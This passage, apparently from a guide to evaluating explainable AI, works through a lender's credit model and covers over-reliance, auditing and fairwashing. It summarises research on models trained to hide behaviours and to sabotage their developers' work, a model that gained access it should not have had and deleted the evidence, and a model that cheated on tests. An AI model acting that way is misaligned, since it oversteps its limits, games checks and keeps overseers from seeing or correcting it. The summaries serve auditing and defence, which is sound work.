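Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Because there are only two answers, anyone who overrules wrong advice decides correctly.

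| | Without explanations | With explanations | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 72 | 78 | **80** |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 90% | 100% |

Explanations raised accuracy from 72% to 78%, but people achieved this by following nearly all the advice, and they became much worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, they followed 75% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a gap of 35 percentage points. With explanations, they followed 95% and 90%, a gap of only five points. Reporting accuracy alone would make the explanations look successful, even though the lender would have got more decisions right by automating them.

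The last column matters because the usual reason for involving a person is to catch the AI's mistakes. In yes-or-no decisions, the effect of the person on accuracy is easy to calculate:

Joint accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the person overrules wrong advice − share where the person overrules right advice

With explanations, people overruled two wrong recommendations and four right ones, which left their accuracy two points below the AI's. If they had overruled 16 wrong recommendations and eight right ones, they would have made 88 correct decisions. The lender should also measure how accurate officers are alone, because officers using the AI can be more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would be without it.

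The comparison can change with the losses from each kind of mistake. Suppose the lender loses 1 unit whenever a right recommendation is overruled and *c* units whenever a wrong one is followed. The total loss is 20 + 8*c* without explanations, 4 + 18*c* with them, and 20*c* if all advice is followed. The loss with explanations is lower than without them only if *c* is below 1.6, and lower than following all advice only if *c* is above 2, so showing explanations is never the best option. If following wrong advice causes three times the loss of overruling right advice, the lender should go back to showing recommendations without explanations.

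Matching the overall level of trust to the model's accuracy isn't enough either. An officer who knew the model was right 80% of the time might follow 80 of the 100 recommendations. If the officer chose them at random, about 64 would be right and 16 wrong. About 4 of the 20 rejected recommendations would also be wrong, so only about 68 decisions would be correct. A trust questionnaire gives one score for the whole system, so the lender has to look at individual decisions to detect this problem.

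The trust scale is more useful when the lender compares two models. The lender could show some officers its real model and others a deliberately worsened copy, each with and without explanations. Explanations that give officers an accurate picture of the model should increase the difference in trust between the two. If the explanations raise trust equally in both, they are only making the system more persuasive.

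### Whether ratings predict good decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, questioned the use of easier measures in place of real decisions. As Shymanski and colleagues summarise their argument, neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models predict well how much an explanation helps a person and an AI work together. They recommend measuring joint performance instead. The same concern applies to the prediction tests that suit a lender's developers, since an officer could learn to predict the model's decisions without learning which are wrong.

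The pension experiment gives more detail, although it measured what people had learned, not whether they relied on advice sensibly. The table shows how people's average ratings correlated with their errors in the test. A negative correlation means that people who gave higher ratings made smaller errors.

| Rating | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice session | −0.39 |
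| How much the explanations helped | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | −0.07 |

Asking people whether they enjoyed the agent revealed almost nothing about their performance. Asking whether practice had prepared them was more informative, but their answers still accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their errors. Even that figure may be too high, because the website showed people their errors and bonuses after each test question, before they filled in the questionnaire. People may have rated the practice highly because they had just seen themselves do well.

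Research on reliance gives little reason to assume that explanations help people reject bad advice. Deng and colleagues cite six papers for the view that explanations may increase reliance on both correct and incorrect advice, as in the worked example. Sokol and Vogt list studies in which explanations had no effect or made performance worse, and others in which even AI experts misread them and trusted the model too much. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

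The "rarely" in the title leaves room for exceptions, and the title suggests that whether people can verify the advice could make a difference. Suppose the model recommends refusal because it has read an applicant's annual income as $2,800. An officer who sees this figure in the explanation can compare it with a payslip and catch the mistake in seconds, but an explanation that says "income −0.25" gives the officer nothing to check. The two explanations could both be faithful and get high ratings.

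Explanations have improved people's own decisions in some cases. In the pension experiment, actionable explanations led to higher bonuses than no explanation, even though people made the final choices alone. This is encouraging for training, but researchers wrote those explanations by hand to teach the task, and attributions from a credit model might teach officers much less.

Changing how people receive advice can also improve reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showing that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. For example, a feature might ask people for their own decision first. If the lender adds both such a feature and explanations, it also needs a group that gets only the feature. Otherwise, it may attribute to the explanations an improvement that came from the feature.

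### Measuring reliance at the lender

Counting how often officers agree with the model overstates its influence, because they would sometimes have made the same decision without it. If officers agree with eight wrong recommendations but had already made the same wrong decision in five of those cases, the advice misled them only three times. The lender can record each officer's decision before and after the recommendation appears and count the changes. Asking for a first decision may itself reduce over-reliance, so the lender should also include a group that isn't asked for one.

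The test also needs enough wrong recommendations. If the model is right 90% of the time, 100 files contain only about ten, and a single decision changes an officer's over-reliance by ten percentage points. The lender can include more wrong recommendations and then adjust the result to the model's normal accuracy:

Joint accuracy = (AI's accuracy × share of right advice followed) + (AI's error rate × share of wrong advice overruled)

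For the group with explanations in the worked example, this gives (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.78, as before. The adjustment assumes that officers behave the same way when the model makes more mistakes than usual. But officers who notice several bad recommendations in a row are likely to become more suspicious. The lender should therefore wait until the test is over to tell officers whether each decision was right, and keep the share of wrong recommendations as close to normal as its budget allows.

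## Measuring whether explanations help people find and fix faults

A developer who finds a fault in a model can correct every decision it affects, while a loan officer who overrules a bad recommendation corrects only one, so developers want explanations that help them debug the model, improve it and keep it safe. The natural metric for debugging is the number of faults they find. For improvement, it is the model's performance after they change it, and for safety, the number of serious faults they catch before those faults harm anyone. A good result on one metric doesn't guarantee good results on the others, since developers can find a fault and fix it badly, or raise a model's accuracy without noticing what was wrong with it.

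The lender can plant faults and see who finds them, let people change the model and measure the result, or track real faults while the model is in use. Each design is more realistic than the one before it but harder to control.

### Planting a known fault

The lender trains several copies of its model and plants faults in some of them. In one copy's training data, a tenth of the files might give monthly income in the field for annual income. In another's, missing debts might appear as zeros. Developers examine the copies, some with explanations and some without, and report what is wrong. The lender can check the reports because it knows which faults it planted. It should decide beforehand how precise a report has to be, since "the model handles income oddly" may not be enough for someone to fix the problem.

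The same approach can test explanations of single errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, showed a small language model 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside each correct option, then one question with the symbol beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the symbol and asked again. If the answer changed, the symbol had caused the error. A second language model then had to decide from an explanation whether the symbol was the cause. The test includes errors with other causes, so explanations that always named the symbol would do badly.

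### Auditing exercises

Language model researchers run larger tests of this kind, called auditing exercises. They train a model to behave badly in a specific way, then ask an investigator to discover what it does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models covering 14 behaviours, including flattering users and inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

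| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| The model's replies when the tool supplies their opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies after the tool shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

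The three best tools only collect more of the model's output, in formats where it conceals less, and don't explain anything. Five tools that read or alter the model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. A lender that tests explanations should therefore include a group that gets extra examples of the model's decisions instead of explanations, because examples are easy to collect and may work better.

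Some results were more impressive. One model was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. But this was one of 12 models the researchers had used to tune their tools, so it isn't a fair test of how well they find new faults.

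Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Investigators who read the conversation summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those without them, and often pursued false leads. In one case, the feature labels pointed to programming problems, but the investigator didn't guess that the model was cheating on programming tests. If explanations don't help the lender's developers find faults, the lender should check whether the developers opened them and whether someone who already knew the fault could see it in them. The developers might need training or a better display rather than a new explanation method.

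*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026), reports a clearer benefit from explanations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One describes a target model's activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate rebuild. The researchers gave this tool to an AI investigator to examine a model with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned in training that the system scoring its answers favoured these habits.

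The investigator had to find that common motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when given other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model and interprets the result cautiously.

How much the explanations helped depended on what other information the investigator had. The figures above are for an investigator that couldn't see the model's training data. When it could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the scoring system's biases, searching worked well and the explanations added nothing. The lender's developers normally have the training data, so the control group should have it too.

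The benefit also depended on what counted as success. The explanations helped to identify the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They did so with good reason, since the old scheme undervalued some valid reports, but the change favours tools that supply such evidence. The lender should settle its marking scheme before the test and, where possible, remove from the reports any sign of which tool each developer used.

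A computed score can't replace these exercises. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests during the training of natural language autoencoders. Scores on all of them improved early on. With longer training, the descriptions kept getting better at rebuilding activations, the proxy metric, but got worse at revealing information an auditor might want, such as when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem.

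### Why planted faults can flatter an explanation

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its activations, whereas a natural fault might be more diffuse. In their own tests, success also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues found that similar tools gave no benefit on natural behaviours, which is another reason to be cautious about results from planted faults.

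Planted faults are still informative. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that found seven of ten planted behaviours and noticed some behaviours that Anthropic had reported in its Claude 4 models. The lender can make its own test more realistic by recreating faults from its past incidents and planting each one in several ways.

Participants in these tests also know there is a fault to find. A developer who knows that every model is faulty will keep looking until they find something, but in ordinary work might stop after ten minutes. Including some models without faults helps. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.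 Random guessing would get all five right about one time in 32.

This result also shows how much can depend on the investigator. An automated agent had already tested the models and written reports, but it identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. The auditor, who does similar work on Anthropic's real models, found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. If a lender gave explanations only to its best developer, that developer might find every fault without using them. The lender should assign developers to groups at random and include some of average skill. It should also choose faults that the control group finds only some of the time, because explanations can't improve the result if the control group finds every fault.

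### Counting false alarms and time

*AuditBench* did not penalize wrong guesses, so an investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones got full marks. A developer who picked ten at random from a list of 20 possible faults would include the planted fault half the time.

Suppose the lender's developers examine 40 models, 20 sound and 20 faulty. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that they never name the wrong fault in a faulty model.

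| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found (out of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms (out of 20 sound models) | 2 | 8 |
| Average time per model | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |

If the lender counted only hits, it would report that explanations raised the success rate from 50% to 70%. But the false alarm rate also rose, from 10% to 40%, and false alarms matter more in practice because most real models are sound. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are faulty and each alarm, true or false, takes two hours to follow up.

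| Next 100 models | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 9 | 36 |
| Time examining models | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| Time following up alarms | 28 hours | 86 hours |
| Total time | 68 hours | 136 hours |

The explanations help find two more faults but double the total time, so each extra fault takes 34 more hours to find. That could be worthwhile if the fault would cause thousands of wrong refusals. But instead of using explanations, the lender could have a second developer check the 86 models that the first developer passed. If the two developers' mistakes were independent, the second check would find 2.5 more faults on average and take about 56 hours. It would probably find fewer, because some faults are hard for everyone. The lender can test this by adding a group that gets a second check instead of explanations.

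False claims in an explanation probably cause some false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders often produce false details, though they usually get the general theme right. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem with a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A lender that scored explanations only on the accuracy of their claims could also end up with vague explanations, which are seldom wrong but give a developer little to investigate.

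### Letting people change the model

In the next design, people use explanations to revise a model, and the metric is the model's performance afterwards. Kenny and colleagues note that performance can mean accuracy, robustness, fairness or whatever else the developers want to improve.

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*, ran an experiment of this kind with 70 healthcare professionals and trainees, who had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes with 80% accuracy. They could exclude features or patients by hand, or choose data problems for the system to correct, then retrain the model and try again. Each person saw one of three dashboards. The first described the training data, including its quality and extreme values. The second described the model, with its most important features and some approximate decision rules. The third combined the two.

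| Dashboard | People who improved the model | Manual attempts that raised accuracy | Automated attempts that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model only | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Combined | **89%** | **75%** | **59%** |

Accuracy after retraining was significantly higher with the combined dashboard than with either of the others, which didn't differ significantly from each other. People found the combined dashboard more demanding. The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust, in how well they felt they understood the system, or in how well they did on a test of their understanding. A lender that measured only trust and understanding would have missed the combined dashboard's advantage in accuracy.

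The experiment had no group without explanations. Every dashboard displayed the model's accuracy, so people might have improved the model just by trying changes and watching whether its accuracy rose.

The researchers also excluded 22 of the 92 recruits because they left questions or tasks unfinished. This left 18 people in the combined group, compared with 25 and 27 in the others. If the groups started equal, the combined group lost about 13 people and the others about four to six each. Those who finished with the more demanding dashboard may therefore have been the most persistent people, who would have done well with any dashboard. Most participants were under 30, and all came from one university's network.

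Kenny and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of people. Each language model made five attempts to improve the diabetes model in each of 100 runs per dashboard. For 12 of the 14, the results were closer to the human ranking (combined, then data, then model) than to its reverse, but clearly so for only five. With three dashboards, a random ranking would be closer to the human one half the time. The human ranking is also uncertain, because the difference between the data and model dashboards wasn't significant. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings are fragile when the human averages are close. The repeat also had no group without explanations.

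The lender can improve this design by giving every developer the same time and the same number of retraining attempts. It should score the final models on a fixed set of applications that the developers never see. Otherwise, someone who tries 20 versions and keeps the best may only have found one that happens to suit the test data. The lender should also run a program that makes the same number of random changes and keeps the best result. If developers with explanations can't beat the program, the explanations aren't guiding their repairs.

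### Following real faults

The most realistic test uses faults that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. It replied in Russian to one message that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

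This is better evidence of practical value than finding a planted fault, because the explanations led to a cause that the researchers could confirm. But there was no comparison group, so searching for English prompts with answers in other languages might have found the same examples just as quickly. A published success also doesn't show how often the tool misled researchers.

Explanations of some real cases can't be confirmed. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of another Claude model that gained access it shouldn't have had and then deleted the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers could already see what the model had done, but the motive added by the explanation is much harder to check.

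The lender can randomly choose which reported faults its developers investigate with explanations, then compare those faults with the rest on the time taken to find the cause, the number of wrong causes pursued, and whether the problem came back after the repair. This could take a long time because the lender may have only a few serious faults each year. It should consider the results alongside those from planted faults but report the two separately.

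Faults that nobody finds are harder to count, but the lender can estimate their number by having two teams search the same model independently. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, six of which the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it has also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, and both teams have missed about four. This is probably an underestimate, because faults that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other.

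### Stating the expected action in advance

These tests may not show why an explanation didn't lead to a repair. It helps to write down beforehand what each piece of information should prompt someone to do. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) provides a catalogue for this, linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, based on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems. The actions include using the system, acting outside it (such as consulting a colleague), and mental actions such as comparing options.

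They illustrate the method with a system that helps child-welfare workers decide which cases to investigate. Its designers might expect a risk score to change workers' decisions. If few workers change their decisions and most discuss the case with a colleague instead, the designers could add information about colleagues' past decisions and see whether workers use it.

The lender could write a similar plan for its developers and officers:

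| Information | Expected action | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Income has an unusually large effect at one branch | A developer compares that branch's files with payslips | The developer finds and corrects the wrong entries |
| The training files most similar to a mistaken refusal | A developer looks for wrong repayment records among them | The retrained model no longer makes the mistake |
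| A warning that an application is unlike the training data | An officer sends it for manual review | Reviewers catch errors that the officer would have missed |

The plan helps the lender locate a failure. If developers see that income has an unusual effect but don't check the files, they may not understand the information or may not have access to the payslips. If they check the files and find nothing wrong, the explanation may have led them to look in the wrong place.

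Mental actions need more care. They made up most of the actions people mentioned in the interviews, with 2,190 instances against 470 for the other two kinds combined. Mansi and colleagues argue that evaluations should include them because they affect what people do next. That seems right, but one doctor's example was "I think I would trust the application more", and an explanation could increase trust without helping anyone find a fault. For debugging, the lender should ask for an observable action after each mental one. For example, if an explanation is meant to help a developer recognise a possible cause, the developer should write that cause down before testing it, so the lender can count how many suspected causes were real.

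## Measuring fairness management

Developers can search for a model's unfair treatment of one ethnic group as they would for any other fault. But a lender that says its explanations "support fairness" could mean four different things, and each needs its own metric.

| Claim | Metric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell a biased model from an unbiased one | Shares of biased and of sound models that developers block | Developers with the same data but no explanations |
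| People judge the system to be fair | Ratings of fairness | Placebic explanations, and a deliberately biased model |
| Decisions made with the explanations are fairer | Difference between groups in officers' decisions | Similar officers without explanations |
| The explanations are equally good for every group | Difference between groups in faithfulness or comprehension | The difference that chance alone would produce |

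Success on one claim doesn't imply success on another. A notice could convince applicants that the lender is fair while hiding the model's use of postcode. Explanations could also be accurate, and equally so for every group, even though the model they describe is unfair.

### Ratings of fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair people think a system is, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that studies of explanations about fairness typically measure only these perceptions, not people's decisions, and that researchers have no standard way of asking the questions.

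Explanations can raise fairness ratings. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people saw a decision as fairer when they got clear reasons specific to them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This is useful if the lender wants refused applicants to feel that it treated them properly. But each applicant sees only one decision, and detecting unequal treatment of groups requires comparing many decisions.

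*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested ratings on a model designed to be unfair. The model predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take. It ignored grades and test scores, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still right 93.7% of the time because almost everyone in the data passed. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

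The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. Another also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The last group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. Every detail was correct, but none revealed what the model based its predictions on. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

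People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people with the least information did. People with the least information rated the model's fairness with respect to race 3.9 out of 7 on average, while both groups with more information rated it 4.8. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

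The rise in agreement is better supported than the race result, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for the four questions asked. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics didn't differ significantly between groups. The experiment had no fair model for comparison and no explanation that named race as a factor. It shows that irrelevant detail can make an unfair model more persuasive, but not that explanations in general do.

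The lender can guard against this by collecting ratings for both a sound model and a biased copy, as with the trust scale. Suppose people rate fairness from 1 to 7:

| | Sound model | Biased model | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Irrelevant detail | 5.6 | 5.2 | **5.4** | 0.4 |
| Accurate explanation | 5.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | **2.6** |

A lender that looked only at average ratings would choose the irrelevant detail and reject the accurate explanation, which has the lowest average because it shows people that the biased model is biased. Ranking the explanations by the difference between the two models' ratings gives the right order.

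### Finding biased predictions

Before testing whether people notice bias, it helps to know whether the explanations contain evidence of it. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They took comments containing words that identify a group, such as "Muslim", and swapped in words for another group. If a model's confidence in its original answer changed a lot, the model was treating the groups differently. They then checked whether the group words had high attributions in the comments where confidence changed most.

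They did with the best of the 16 attribution methods and variants. Methods that work by removing words have an advantage here, because removing a word is much like swapping it. But a gradient method also did well, including against language models that judged whether each prediction relied on bias. The table covers about 4,000 predictions on comments that mention race.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average change in confidence, flagged | Average change, not flagged |
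|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution (highest half) | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 86 | 0.07 points | 2.59 points |

Qwen3-4B had made the predictions itself, and those it flagged as biased were fairer than the rest.

Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by the average attribution given to words that identify a group, then compared this ranking with how much swapping those words changed each model's predictions on new comments. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in a small sample and measuring the change directly. The direct approach ranked four versions of one language model perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also alter a model's attributions,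 so attributions from different models aren't comparable. Neither approach predicted differences in error rates between groups better than chance.

Faithfulness scores didn't indicate which explanation methods would detect bias. Some methods had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than closely related methods but were much worse at detecting biased predictions. A lender that wants to use explanations for fairness checks should therefore test how well they detect biased predictions. It can use attributions to pick out suspicious decisions by one model, but it should compare models by measuring how they behave.

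Attributions also helped to reduce bias. When the researchers penalised models during training for relying on these words, the models consistently showed smaller differences between groups in the share of toxic comments they missed, with little loss of accuracy.

### Whether decisions become fairer

An officer who knows that a model is biased may still make biased decisions, so the lender also needs to compare officers' decisions across groups. It has to choose the fairness criterion before seeing the results, because otherwise it could report whichever criterion had improved. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another, and an officer approves exactly those people. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the officer has refused nobody who would have repaid. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard,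 2026) points out that several common fairness criteria can't all hold when groups' repayment rates differ like this.

Daish and colleagues tested how explanations affect decisions in imaginary parole hearings. Their 48 participants decided whether to release offenders. The researchers had made the offenders' criminal histories independent of race and sex. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

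Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts led to fairer decisions. When people used the charts, their accuracy, their rate of denying parole, and their rate of wrongly denying it all differed significantly less between groups than when they decided alone. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The tool's usability score fell from 75.8 without AI to 65.2 with the charts.

However, people made more decisions in some conditions than in others, which matters because the researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap. Someone who decides eight cases sees four offenders of each race, so one extra mistake with either race creates a gap of 25 points. With more cases, chance tends to produce smaller gaps. The last row of the table shows the estimated average gap for an unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right in every case.

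| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Race gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Sex gap in accuracy | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from luck | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance could therefore explain the whole decline in these gaps. Real gaps can be slightly smaller than the estimate because some cases are easier than others. Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran before the experiment. But the close match in the table is a good reason to repeat the experiment before relying on its result.

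The charts were also randomly generated and had no connection with the AI's advice. If they did make people fairer, they may have worked as a reminder to think about bias. The lender can test this by giving one group only a one-sentence warning that the model may be biased. It should give every officer the same number of files in each condition. To measure the effect of luck, it can shuffle the group labels on each officer's files many times, recalculate the gap each time, and subtract the average from the officer's real gap.

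These results may seem to conflict, since more information made an unfair model look better in one experiment and supposedly made people fairer in another. But the studies differ in what they showed and measured:

| | Correll and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Daish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Accuracy and details of the data | Attributions to words that identify a group | A chart of the AI's supposed bias |
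| Model | Biased by design | Biased to varying degrees | Simulated advice, balanced across groups |
| Measure | People's agreement and ratings | Match between attributions and the effect of swapping words | Differences between groups in people's decisions |

The most important difference is probably whether the information was relevant to fairness. The details that Correll and colleagues added did not help people judge fairness, whereas the attributions showed which words mattered. Nobody has compared all three kinds of information on the same task, so this remains a guess.

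### Proxy features

In the hate-speech experiments, the evidence of bias was a word that named the group. But the lender's model may never receive an applicant's ethnicity, in which case ethnicity's attribution will be zero or missing. That is weak evidence of fairness if postcode carries much of the same information. Features that stand in for a protected attribute are called proxies, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that they make removing the protected attribute ineffective.

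*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports that, on a standard income dataset, race had an average SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received the favourable prediction only 56% as often as another. The paper attributes this disparity to proxies for race, though differences in income between the groups could also account for some of it. A reader who saw only the SHAP importance of race would have missed the disparity.

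The lender can look for proxies by averaging attributions separately for each group. If SHAP compares everyone with the same reference, the gap between two groups' average scores splits exactly into gaps between their average attributions. Suppose the model subtracts 0.10 from the approval score in certain postcodes, where 20% of group A and 80% of group B live:

| Feature | Average attribution, group A | Average attribution, group B | Gap |
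|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | −0.02 | −0.08 | **0.06** |
| Income | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| Everything else | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Total | +0.02 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

Postcode accounts for three-quarters of the gap, although ethnicity has no attribution at all.

This doesn't show that postcode is only a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a US Federal Reserve definition of a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only because of its association with a group. The lender can therefore check whether postcode still predicts default among applicants of the same ethnicity. It should also check how well all the model's inputs together predict ethnicity, because features can act as a proxy in combination even if none does alone.

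Feature attributions are less reliable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* warns that if postcode and income are closely correlated, retraining the model with a different random seed could move postcode from third to eighth place in the attributions. An audit based on the ranking would then be little better than chance. Part of that change may reflect a real difference between the models, because two trained models can rely on different features. The deployed model's approval rates for each group are easier to measure and don't depend on how an attribution method divides credit among features.

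### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means giving a favourable explanation of an unfair model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) studies a form in which the explanation is itself a simpler model. For example, a dishonest lender could train a simple model to copy the real model's decisions as closely as possible while treating groups more equally, then show the regulator the simple model. Faithfulness here is the share of decisions on which the two models agree.

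High faithfulness doesn't rule out this trick, because a few disagreements can hide a large gap. Suppose the real model approves 540 of 900 majority applicants (60%) and 40 of 100 minority applicants (40%). The simple model copies every decision except 20 minority refusals, which it changes to approvals. It approves 60% of both groups, so the gap disappears, but it still agrees with the real model on 980 of 1,000 decisions, a faithfulness of 98%. The lender needs to misrepresent fewer decisions when the minority is smaller.

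Aïvodji and colleagues built explanations that were less than half as unfair as the real models but still more than 92% faithful on data about income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card default. The income result is stronger evidence than the credit result, because the real models' gap between groups in favourable predictions was 16 or 17 points on the income data, while their gaps on the credit data were four points or less, which left little unfairness to hide. The explanations also stayed about as faithful for people they weren't built for, and even for other models. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that changes in faithfulness are unlikely to expose fairwashing.

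Differences in faithfulness between groups are more informative. In the example above, the simple model is 100% faithful for the majority and 80% for the minority. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that such a difference can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable when an explanation is imperfect. Someone who is fairwashing can also take care to avoid the difference. With 500 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the simple model could turn 50 majority approvals into refusals and 50 minority refusals into approvals, which would make it 90% faithful for both groups.

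The direction of the errors would still reveal the trick. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that:

Explanation's gap − model's gap = average error for one group − average error for the other

Each case counts as +1 if the explanation wrongly shows an approval, −1 if it wrongly shows a refusal, and 0 if it is correct. In the last example, both sides equal −20 points (0 − 20 on the left and −10 − 10 on the right). But a regulator with enough data for this check could compare the real model's approval rates directly. Fairwashing is most dangerous when the regulator sees only the explanations.

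Attributions can also be manipulated. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an attack on SHAP and on LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. Both methods test the model on artificial inputs, many of them unlike real files. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on real files but not on inputs that look unlike them, so the discriminating feature gets a low attribution. In these tests, a metric called AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones, which is encouraging for detecting known kinds of attack.

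A lender can fairwash even with true statements. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have led to approval, a counterfactual notice that mentions only income is faithful but conceals the role of postcode.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after the fact can never prove that a model reasons fairly. That seems right, so an attribution that shows nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is fair. Such explanations can still reveal unfairness, though. If an attribution shows that the model uses postcode, for example, that use deserves investigation.

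### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An honest lender's explanations may also be less faithful for some applicants than for others. Suppose they are 95% faithful for 900 applicants from one group and 75% faithful for 100 from another:

(900 × 95% + 100 × 75%) ÷ 1,000 = 93%

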